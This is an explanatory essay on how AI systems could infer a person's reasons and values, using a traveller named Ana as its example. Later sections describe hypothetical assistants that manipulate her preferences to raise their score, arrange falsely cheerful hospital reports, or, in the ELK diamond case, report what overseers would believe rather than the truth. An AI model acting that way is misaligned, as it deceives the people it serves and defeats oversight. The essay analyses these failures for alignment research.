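Realists such as Jerry Fodor say that a desire is a state inside a person that represents something and helps to cause what they do. On this view, an interpretation can fit all of someone's behaviour and still be false. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann supports this view. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Suppose one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while another estimates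 it from how confident Bob looks and calls if it is low. Both make the same move, but anyone who could see how each of them reached it would know what she wanted. The observer would still have to establish that the part of her brain that seemed to represent the cards really did.

Armstrong's post, an informal version of the argument, describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it wants. The observer knows the machine's entire program, but the program gives no reason to prefer any of these descriptions. One reader of the post concluded that there are no true ways to divide behaviour into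 planning and wants, only useful ones.

People are much more complex than this machine, so there is more inside them that could settle the question. Ana's planning uses her father's location, the visiting hours and the date, and a realist can point to this as evidence of what she wants. But if both her promise and her guilt about a long absence motivate her, there may be no fact about which is the real reason for the trip. A realist and a follower of Dennett can disagree about that and still agree that she doesn't want to miss Saturday morning.

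## Reasons and the making of preferences

Imagine two versions of Ana, both with a father in hospital in Lisbon. The promise-keeper has told him she will be there on Saturday morning. The anxious flyer has told him only that she will come at the weekend, but she dreads take-offs and wants as few as possible. Both prefer the direct flight to the overnight one, so their bookings don't reveal their motives until circumstances change.

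| What changes | The anxious flyer | The promise-keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Books the direct flight | Books the direct flight |
| The app adds an overnight train that arrives at one o'clock on Saturday | Takes the train | Still books the direct flight |
| The hospital discharges her father on Thursday and she hears about it | Still avoids the second take-off | Reconsiders, and may take the cheap flight |
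| The airline adds a stop to the direct flight, which still lands on Friday night | Looks for another way to travel | Still books it |

A program that stored only the ranking of the two flights would have no entry for the train. Someone who knows each person's reasons can make a reasonable guess in every row, because the reasons identify what matters to that person about the direct flight.

### The question "why?"

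Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) counts an action as intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason for acting in reply. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls this approach "strikingly social", because it starts from a question people ask each other.

People sometimes reject the question "Why did you do that?" If Ana ticked a box for travel insurance without noticing, she will say she didn't know she was doing it. If a loud noise makes her drop the phone, "I was startled" gives a cause but not a reason for doing it. Someone who answers "for no particular reason", however, accepts the question and has nothing more to tell. Ana might say that about her aisle seat, but if she said it about paying three times as much for a ticket, we would have trouble understanding her.

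"Why?" can also be a request for evidence. If Ana predicts that she will be tired on Saturday and someone asks why, she may answer that she never sleeps well in strange beds. Her answer supports the prediction, but being tired isn't something she will do for a reason.

When someone gives a reason for doing something, we can often ask for the reason behind it. Ana is tapping the screen to book the direct flight. She wants that flight so that she can be in Lisbon on Friday night, and she wants to be there then so that she can be with her father in the morning, as she promised. Anscombe thought that such a series of questions ends when the person gives a *desirability characterisation*, a description that shows what they see as good about the thing they want. After that, it no longer makes sense to ask "What for?" An assistant that knows Ana's reasons knows that it can replace the flight but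 not the visit, unless a video call would also keep the promise.

Anscombe also noticed that a person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. If the promise-keeper learns that the direct flight now lands on Saturday afternoon, she can no longer book it in order to be there in the morning, but the anxious flyer can learn this and still book it for the same reason as before.

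### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) divides a person's reason for acting into an attitude and a belief. The attitude favours actions of a certain kind, and may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The belief is that the action is of that kind. For example, someone who takes a direct flight to keep a promise thinks she should keep her promises and believes that the flight will let her keep this one.

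A person can have both the attitude and the belief and act in line with them, but for a different reason. Suppose a third Ana has made the promise and also dreads take-offs. She remembers the promise as she books, and it would justify the expense, but she books only because of the dread. Both reasons fit what she did, so something else must make one of them her actual reason. Davidson's answer was that her actual reason is the one that caused the booking. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, takes the main argument for this to be that there is no real alternative. Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern or a context, but Ana's booking fits the patterns of both a promise-keeper and an anxious flyer.

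Anscombe had denied that motives are causes, and philosophers still disagree. Capraru argues in *Why are people often rational?* that several opponents of the causal view have met Davidson's challenge, so the view's supporters need a better argument. His own is that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like a huge coincidence.

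Causation isn't sufficient either. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and there is no agreed account of what that way is.

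To predict what Ana will do, an assistant needs to know which of her reasons makes a difference. Seeing what she does when one of them no longer applies can mislead. If the promise and the dread were each enough to make her choose the direct flight, she will still take it after her father's discharge, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the promise never mattered. The assistant would also have to see what she does when the promise still holds but the dread gives her no reason to prefer one route, for example when every route involves one take-off.

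### Preferences built from reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers treat preferences as basic when people actually construct them. They call "preference" a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another in some sense. That sense may be a tendency to choose the option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is best all things considered. Ana might enjoy trains more, judge that she should fly direct, and choose the cheapest fare out of habit, so each sense gives a different ranking.

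On this view, a preference comes from reasons, which may be desires, evaluative judgements or acts of will, such as a decision to pursue a certain career. Many of these reasons involve thick evaluative concepts, such as "loyal" or "wasteful", which both describe and evaluate. Applying such a concept can take several steps. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and then whether the action contributed to it, which a program can't determine from a list of prices and arrival times.

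Preferences are enough if the options are described in full, as an economist could point out. Ana prefers "the direct flight, with a promise to keep" to the overnight flight, but she might not prefer "the direct flight, with her father at home" to it. Describing options this fully would make the list of comparisons as unmanageable as TABLE. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the list would also give little guidance in a new situation.

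Promises are also hard to capture with reward functions that score one moment at a time. Whether Ana keeps a promise by arriving on Saturday morning depends on what she said earlier in the week. Unless the description of each moment includes a record of the promise, the function must give the same score to a visit that keeps her word and one that nobody expected.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions with three stages: *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. A person first assesses the options separately by each value that matters. They then combine these assessments into an overall ranking as far as they can, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. Finally, they act on the ranking.

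Suppose the promise-keeper has three values: loyalty, thrift and rest.

| Option | Loyalty | Thrift | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | Keeps the promise | €310 | A night in a proper bed |
| Overnight flight | Breaks it | €90 | A night in an airport |
| Overnight train | Breaks it | €140 | A night in a narrow berth |

She could combine these values in more than one way. She might give loyalty absolute priority and consider the other values only among options that keep her word. Or she might have an exchange rate, and pay up to €400 extra to keep the promise. The direct flight costs €220 more than the overnight one, so she would choose it either way. But if its price rose to €600, the difference would be €510. Leaving rest aside, she would then break her promise if she had the exchange rate, but pay if loyalty had priority. An assistant could not predict her choice from her values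 alone, without also knowing how she combined them.

Ana's ranking may stay incomplete below first place. The train costs €50 more than the overnight flight but offers a better night's rest, and she may have no view about which is better overall. She doesn't need one unless the direct flight sells out. If her father goes home, the options no longer differ on loyalty, but her assessments of thrift and rest stay the same. The model therefore works out her new ranking from assessments it already has.

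Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research direction, with no experiment to support it. They also don't claim that people go through all three stages every time. Someone who has booked aisle seats for years can act on a stored result, and an observer can still explain the habit by the values behind it.

### A formula for motivating properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List gave a similar idea a precise form in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013). Each option has a set of properties, but only some properties motivate a particular person at a particular time. Write M(x) for the set of option x's properties that motivate her. Her preferences then follow the rule

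x is at least as good as y ⇔ M(x) ≥ M(y)

where ≥ is a *weighing relation*, which ranks sets of properties. The weighing relation stays the same when different properties start or stop motivating her.

Suppose the properties are "keeps the promise", "cheap" (under €150) and "at most one take-off". The promise-keeper cares about the price, but more about the promise. For her, the direct flight counts as {keeps the promise}, while the overnight flight and the train count as {cheap}, so she flies direct. The anxious flyer cares about the price, but more about take-offs. For her, the direct flight is {at most one take-off}, the overnight flight is {cheap}, and the train is both, so she takes the train. After the discharge, the direct flight has no property that motivates the promise-keeper, so a cheap option becomes better. Nothing changes for the anxious flyer. The rule gives the same answers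 as the table of the two Anas.

Dietrich and List proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they meet two conditions, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate her. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property starts to motivate her, her ranking of options that lack it must not change. For instance, if Ana started to care about legroom, she would have to rank two cramped flights as she did before.

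The theory also explains some choices that look inconsistent. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. This breaks Samuelson's consistency condition, because he has chosen medium over small and then small over medium. Dietrich and List's later work allows properties that depend on what else is on offer, such as "largest on the plate", which makes the guest's choices consistent. An observer still can't tell from the slices alone that politeness motivates him.

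### Hard choices

The formula makes the train and the overnight flight equally good for the promise-keeper only because it leaves out rest. When rest is included, she may find that neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options need not be equal just because neither is better.

Chang's argument uses a small improvement. Suppose the train fare drops from €140 to €135. Ana certainly prefers the cheaper train to the same train at the old price, but she may still be unable to say that it is better than the flight. If the train and the flight had been exactly equally good, the cheaper train would now be better than the flight, so the two were not equal to begin with. Chang calls such options *on a par* and treats this as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

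No utility function can represent such a case. It would assign a number to each option, and if neither the train's number nor the flight's is higher, the two are equal, so any improvement to the train would put it ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the space between such options a *preferential gap*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. They cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and suggest alternatives to a single number, such as a range of numbers for each option or a separate score for each value at stake.

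Other philosophers explain hard choices differently. Ana may not know which option is better or, as John Broome has argued, "better" may be too vague to settle the matter. All of these explanations are consistent with what she says about the cheaper train, so the example doesn't show which is right.

In practice, an assistant may read too much into Ana's next choice. If the direct flight sells out and she picks the train, she may have settled a question that her reasons left open. Under a Boltzmann model, her choice would count as evidence that the train was better for her. Even if she were observed choosing each option half the time, the model would imply that the two were equally good and that a €5 discount would make her slightly more likely to take the train. Such a small shift would be very hard to detect in anyone's bookings, but Ana can tell the assistant that she doesn't think either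 option is better.

Chang also thinks that a person can create a reason in a hard choice by committing to one option. If Ana commits to being someone who travels by train, she gains a reason to take the train next time. Before she commits, an assistant could not find the correct answer by searching her past, because that answer would not exist yet.

### Wants that never show in a choice

People also care about many things they never get to choose. Ana wants the night nurse to be kind to her father, his neighbour to keep an eye on the flat, and his old friends to visit. She may never do anything that reveals these wants. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx uses the term *value generalization problem* for the task of predicting the rest of someone's values from a small sample.

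His solution relies on values having a rational structure, in which some give rise to others. If Ana wants her father to recover and believes that he needs his tablets to do so, she probably wants him to take them. A system can therefore infer values from other values, using the same kind of Bayesian reasoning it uses for actions. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ana cares about her father's recovery. It expects 95% of people who care about a parent's recovery to want the parent to take the tablets, compared with 30% of those who don't. The probability that Ana wants her father to take them is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.885, although she has never made a choice about tablets. De Font-Reaulx thinks the widespread use of simple utility functions has hidden this possibility, because these functions don't show how one value depends on another.

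The inference also depends on Ana's beliefs. If she thinks the tablets are making her father worse, the same concern for his recovery will make her want him to stop taking them. And some values may not follow from any others. An assistant could know everything about her love for her father and still not know whether she cares about football. It would need separate evidence for that, such as what she says or what similar people care about.

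### Reasons invented afterwards

Choices reveal little about reasons, and asking people for their reasons can also mislead, because they often don't know why they did something and give a reason anyway. Davidson accepted that a person could be wrong about their own reasons "on rare occasions", but psychologists have found settings in which this is common.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person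 acts on, from reasons that merely explain an action. The position of the stockings explains the shoppers' choices but was not a motivating reason for them.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% when the researchers included people who later claimed to have noticed. In the other cases, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were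 about as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

People may not know their reasons any better when a choice matters to them. Stockings and strangers' faces give people little to reason about, unlike the flights Ana spent an evening on, but Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg obtained a similar result with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They secretly reversed statements on a questionnaire that 160 people had just filled in, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements they were shown. Many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had said.

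Supporters of reasons can reply that a stated reason also indicates what a person would stand by. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some psychologists, including Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, deny that reasons typically cause what people do but hold that reasons can still justify it. Ana says that she flew direct because of her promise. If she really did so because she dreads take-offs, her answer is a bad explanation of the booking, but it could still be a good guide to what an assistant should do for her. For example, she would want a warning if the flight might land too late.

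The reply works better for helping Ana than for predicting her. Suppose she always gives the promise as her reason but acts only from dread. An assistant that believed her would expect her to accept a new stop on the direct flight, but she would refuse. Her refusal would still be useful evidence, because the assistant could ask about the stop and might learn of a fear she had never mentioned. It can also be hard to tell what she would stand by. The people who defended the reversed moral statements seemed to stand by them, at least until the researchers explained the trick.

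### Which version of Ana?

Ana's preferences also change with time and circumstances. On Tuesday she may be willing to spend a night in an airport to save €220, but on Friday evening, after a long week, she may find the idea unbearable. A system that learned her preferences on one day would then be wrong about them on the other. Her reasons can explain some of this change, because rest matters more to her when she is exhausted. But an assistant booking on Tuesday for Friday still has to choose between following her judgement on Tuesday and the one she may have on Friday.

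The choice is harder when the assistant causes the change. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their mathematical model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the system's actions can affect how it changes. It may then be easier for a system to score well by changing the person's preferences than by satisfying the ones they already have.

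Suppose Ana rates each of ten trips out of 10, and the assistant aims for the highest total. If it finds her good direct flights, she rates each trip 7, for a total of 70. It could instead book cheap flights with overnight stops and spend the first two trips persuading her that the stops are an adventure. She rates those two trips 4 each, but comes to love such flights and rates the other eight 9 each, for a total of 80. By her original standards, those eight trips might deserve only 3 each, for a total of 32, so whether the assistant did well depends on whether the trips are judged by her original preferences or her new ones.

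Neither Ana's original standards nor her final ones are always the right ones to use. If only her original standards count, the assistant has to keep avoiding second take-offs even after she has taken a course and overcome her fear. If only her final standards count, the assistant may steer her towards whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. It could try to estimate how her preferences would have developed without its influence, but nobody can observe that. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it fails to give useful help.

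Anscombe discussed a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. A model of Ana should work like the detective's list, in that the model has to fit what she wants. An assistant that changes her until she fits its model is using the model like the shopper's list.

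Asking people for their reasons might help to separate acceptable changes in preference from manipulation. If Ana now prefers trains because she has learned how reliable they are, she can give that as her reason, and it counts in favour of the train. If she prefers them only because the assistant has put them first for a year, she may have no such reason. But the choice-blindness experiments weaken this test, since people readily find reasons for preferences that somebody else has planted. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues found that participants who had explained choosing a face they had actually rejected were later more likely to choose it. Ana would at least need to know how the assistant had influenced her before her reasons could count as evidence that she accepted the change.

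### Programs that learn reasons and values

Researchers have started to build systems that collect or learn people's values directly. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a chatbot that interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Its questions were meant to get past slogans to what a person would pay attention to when responding well. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about 89% thought the result was fair. Those figures measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a description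 of their values that predicts their choices badly.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught programs the value systems of simulated people. In one simulation, drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency crossed part of Shanghai's road network. The program received the names of these values but had to learn what made a route more comfortable or efficient. When the researchers combined the scores it had learned for each value using the drivers' true priorities, the results matched the drivers' preferences between pairs of routes every time. In a firefighting simulation, where the values followed more complicated rules, they matched in over 98% of cases.

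*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups whose members weigh the same values differently. On comparisons held out from training, its method agreed with simulated firefighters 96.8% of the time, against 92.2% for the best competing method. For simulated drivers, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. Every method compared had separate scores for each value, so the results don't show whether separate values predict better than a single overall preference. The simulated people also decided by a weighted sum of their values, as the programs assumed, so they never faced one of Chang's hard choices.

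Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested real people on new choices in *From Weights to Words*. They start from the problem that options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes the small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible explanations. A language model asked to explain the choice would rarely mention the alphabet.

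The researchers therefore had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and then group the reasons into ten dimensions. The dimensions included emotional depth and humour for films, and privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas. The researchers linked each dimension to a direction in an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents an option's description. About 450 people each made 20 choices between films, and another 450 each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas. A program used some of each person's choices to estimate how much each dimension mattered to them, and then predicted other choices they had made. Some participants also corrected the program's guesses about what had mattered to them.

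| Comparison | Change in accuracy on moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions from written reasons, compared with ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Letting people keep or remove the program's guesses, compared with no corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Letting people choose how much each dimension mattered, compared with no corrections | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

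Random directions are easy to beat, so a harder comparison used the ten directions along which the options varied most, which a program can find without using any reasons. The dimensions based on reasons did better than these ten on moral dilemmas but only about as well on films.

The corrections come closest to testing whether a person's own account of their reasons adds information beyond their choices. In three of the four cases, the corrections improved predictions by two to five percentage points. In the fourth, people kept or removed guesses about their taste in films. They clearly preferred the resulting summary of themselves, but it predicted their choices no better than a summary made without their help, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

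One pair of experiments provides modest evidence that reasons improve predictions about people. The new choices in the experiments were of the same kind as the old ones. Nobody heard that the circumstances behind an earlier choice had changed, as Ana's would if her father went home. Reasons should help most when circumstances change in this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that corrections were most useful when the program had data on only a few choices, and that their advantage shrank as the data grew. An assistant might have years of data on Ana's seats and airlines, but it will probably have only one or two examples of her booking a flight to a sick parent.

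## What a person's wants are about

Ana wants her father to be comfortable in hospital. She can't feel what he feels, so she relies on what the nurses tell her and how he sounds on the phone. If her AI assistant has learned only that she is relieved when the nurses say he is comfortable, it could satisfy her by getting the ward to send cheerful reports while her father lies awake in pain.

The AI researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). From the inside, he writes, the items in a person's picture of the world seem to point to real things, but it can be hard to say which things, if any. Applied to Ana, his argument runs as follows:

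1. Ana values the actual state of the world, not her estimate of it. She wants her father to be comfortable even if she never finds out whether he is.
2. What she values is described in terms of her own picture of the world, which contains fathers, nurses and comfort. She doesn't care about molecules for their own sake, and people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
3. Most of the items in that picture are latent variables. Ana infers them from what she sees and hears.
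4. A latent variable may correspond to nothing in the world, or to nothing in the picture of the world that an AI system uses.
5. So Ana's values depend on things that may not exist outside her picture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a system to learn them.

Someone who thinks that only a person's own experiences matter to them would reject the first premise. But if Ana discovered that the reports were false, she would say that she had been deceived into thinking she had what she wanted, not that she had it until she found out.

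The fourth premise is only that a latent variable *may* correspond to nothing. Wentworth thinks many do correspond to something. For example, an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that it can learn about others by examining one. He therefore concludes that researchers first need a way to tell when a latent variable corresponds to something, and to what, rather than that values are impossible to learn.

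### Atrocities, strangers and ghosts

In Wentworth's first case, an AI system tries to find out what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so they rank the worlds with and without the genocide about equally. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news broadcasts. The person ranks worlds with such pictures low, and the system may conclude that the person wants atrocities to stay out of the news.

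The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. That would work for someone with unlimited time to think and an accurate picture of the world. Real people can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and some actions don't fit their picture of the world at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to understand.

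His second case is about strangers. Ana wants people she will never meet to be happy. Like her wish for the night nurse to be kind, this wish doesn't show in her choices, and it wouldn't show in them even if she had none of the biases that Armstrong and Mindermann studied.

The third case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to think that they are. If there are no ghosts, what should an AI system do for this person?

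An obvious answer is that the system can do nothing, since there are no ghosts to please. In a set of clarifications and variations on Wentworth's problem, Abram Demski, another AI researcher, described a harder case in which people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and justify being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives that way. Someone who then learned that ghosts don't exist might no longer know what was right. They would eventually settle on something, but they don't trust in advance that it would be good, so a system that predicted their reaction perfectly still wouldn't have found what they want. They would need time, and perhaps help, to think it through.

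A critic can reply that most of this person's wants would survive. The person probably loves their family, for example, and that love doesn't depend on ghosts. So someone is unlikely to lose all their values this way, but the question remains of what to do about the wants that did depend on ghosts. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontological crisis* gives a more familiar example, a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of life.

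### Ana's estimate and her father's comfort

Wentworth states the problem for an idealized person who always chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Ana, this can be written as

EU(a) = Σ P_Ana(z | o, a) × u(z)

Here a is an action, o is everything she has observed, and z is one possible setting of all the latent variables in her picture, such as her father being comfortable and his neighbour being happy. P_Ana is the probability she gives to z, and u(z) is how much she values it. The sum is over every possible z.

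The formula shows why her choices don't reveal how much she cares about strangers. Suppose u(z) is the value of her father's comfort plus the value of a stranger's happiness. If neither of two flights affects the stranger, the stranger's happiness adds the same amount to both sums and cancels when she compares them. She can therefore choose correctly without thinking about the stranger, and she would make the same choice whether she cared about the stranger a great deal or not at all.

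The formula also separates u(z), which depends on how her father really is, from EU(a), which depends on what she believes. Suppose Ana thinks he is equally likely to be comfortable or uncomfortable. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the ward will report he is comfortable if he is, and a 20% chance if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, a good report raises her estimate of the probability that he is comfortable to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, and a bad one lowers it to 0.11. Suppose that 0.5 is the correct starting probability, and that moving him to a quieter room would raise it to 0.7.

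| What the assistant does without telling Ana | Probability that her father is comfortable | Ana's average estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Has him moved to a quieter room | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gets the ward to send a good report whatever his condition | 0.50 | 0.82 |

An assistant that maximizes Ana's estimate of her father's comfort will arrange the reports, while one that maximizes his actual comfort will move him. The second assistant still depends on Ana's understanding, because nothing else defines what counts as comfort.

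The assistant could use Ana's model of the world for everything, but her model may be wrong. If she assumes that a quiet patient is comfortable, an assistant that shares the assumption will conclude that her father is comfortable when a sedative stops him from complaining. The assistant could instead use its own model, which might predict his heart rate, movements and drug levels very accurately. But if nothing in that model is labelled "comfortable", her utility function has no input. Designers can improve the assistant's model, as Wentworth points out, but they can't choose the person's.

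### Translating a goal into a new picture

Nearly a decade earlier, de Blanc (2011) studied a similar problem within a single machine in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An *ontology* here is the set of states or things that a model of the world contains. If a programmer defines a machine's goal in one ontology and the machine later adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. In his example, a programmer gives a machine the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms.

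Defining the goal by what the machine's sensors record would avoid the crisis, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because people want machines to change the world, and a machine might instead manipulate a signal that only stands in for the change. Ana's cheerful reports are such a signal.

His own method translates the goal from the old model into the new one. If U gives a value to every state in the old model, and φ converts each new state into old ones, then U(φ(x)) gives a value to the new state x. To find φ, a program also looks for a conversion from old states to new ones. It adjusts both conversions until they let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

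He tested this on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor then turns out to have five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones, so the machine's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

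In this example, the two models have nearly the same structure and the goal is a place the machine can recognize. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Another weakness is that the program always returns the best translation it can find, however bad, even for a goal about ghosts. Demski would prefer a system that recognizes when no good translation exists.

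### Categories that any good learner would find

Translation would be easier if people and machines tended to form the same concepts. The *natural abstraction* hypothesis is that they do, because some categories are so useful for prediction that almost any capable learner would find them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that certain concepts are guaranteed to translate.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that it accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so that once we know it, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. A latent variable is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out. For example, we can estimate the temperature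 of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable part of it, and once we know the temperature, the exact state of one part gives almost no further information about a distant part.

If Ana's latent variable is natural, then it is a function of any latent variable the assistant uses. The assistant's variable must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Ana's variable can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and the assistant's variable must determine it. No other kind of latent variable has this guarantee, because the assistant could use X₁ or X₂ as its own latent variable.

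The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. Both batches nearly always have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that a person who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

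Suppose X₁ is what the day nurse sees of Ana's father and X₂ is what the night nurse sees. If he groans whenever he is in pain, either nurse's notes alone show whether he is in pain, and redundancy holds. If he hides his pain during the day, the day notes don't show it, and the guarantee no longer applies. A ghost that leaves no observable trace also fails the condition. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. The two agents still have to find out which of their words refer to which latent variables.

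Wentworth and Lorell's examples, such as gases and biased dice, are unlike most of what people care about. The June 2026 post *A Test Suite for Concepts* makes this complaint and proposes testing the mathematics on a varied list of examples, including balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an ideal gas, dogs, a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. Neither the post nor its follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, reports results from these tests. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers.

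Readers of the June post suggested harder examples. One was "chair", because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats may have nothing in common except that a person can sit on them. Another was "honesty". A reader pointed out that the word includes a judgement that the behaviour is good. "Comfortable" has both features. A hard mattress, a familiar voice and a dose of morphine are alike only in what they do for a patient, and calling him comfortable partly evaluates his condition. A learner with no interest in people's welfare might have little reason to group these things together.

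### Getting a system to report what it knows

Even if the assistant's picture contains the information Ana needs, she still has to get it out. Getting an AI system to honestly report what it has worked out, including about things people can't check, is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each plan it might follow. Some plans leave the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show it still in place. To predict the camera image correctly in the second case, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera.

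Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope it becomes a *direct translator*, which converts what the system has worked out into human terms, but it may become a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers in training and differ only when the video is misleading. If Ana asked whether her father was comfortable, a direct translator would answer based on his condition, while a human simulator would give the answer she would reach after reading the reports.

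Christiano and colleagues tried to find training methods that would favour the translator, and then looked for ways that each could fail:

- **Penalize complicated reporters.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while a translator only has to look up the relevant facts. But if the system's model of the world is big enough, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person.
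- **Penalize reporters that wait for the system's final prediction.** A translator can answer as soon as the system has worked out that the thief will take the diamond. But suppose the thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. The system can then tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
- **Reward reporters whose answers vary more.** According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter can defeat this proposal by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers and picking any story that fits the video.

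These counterexamples show what could happen in the worst case, not what usually happens. Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system's own model makes most probable. Suppose the people or programs grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that imitates the graders instead of an honest one. If the graders do make mistakes during training, and their mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the graders.

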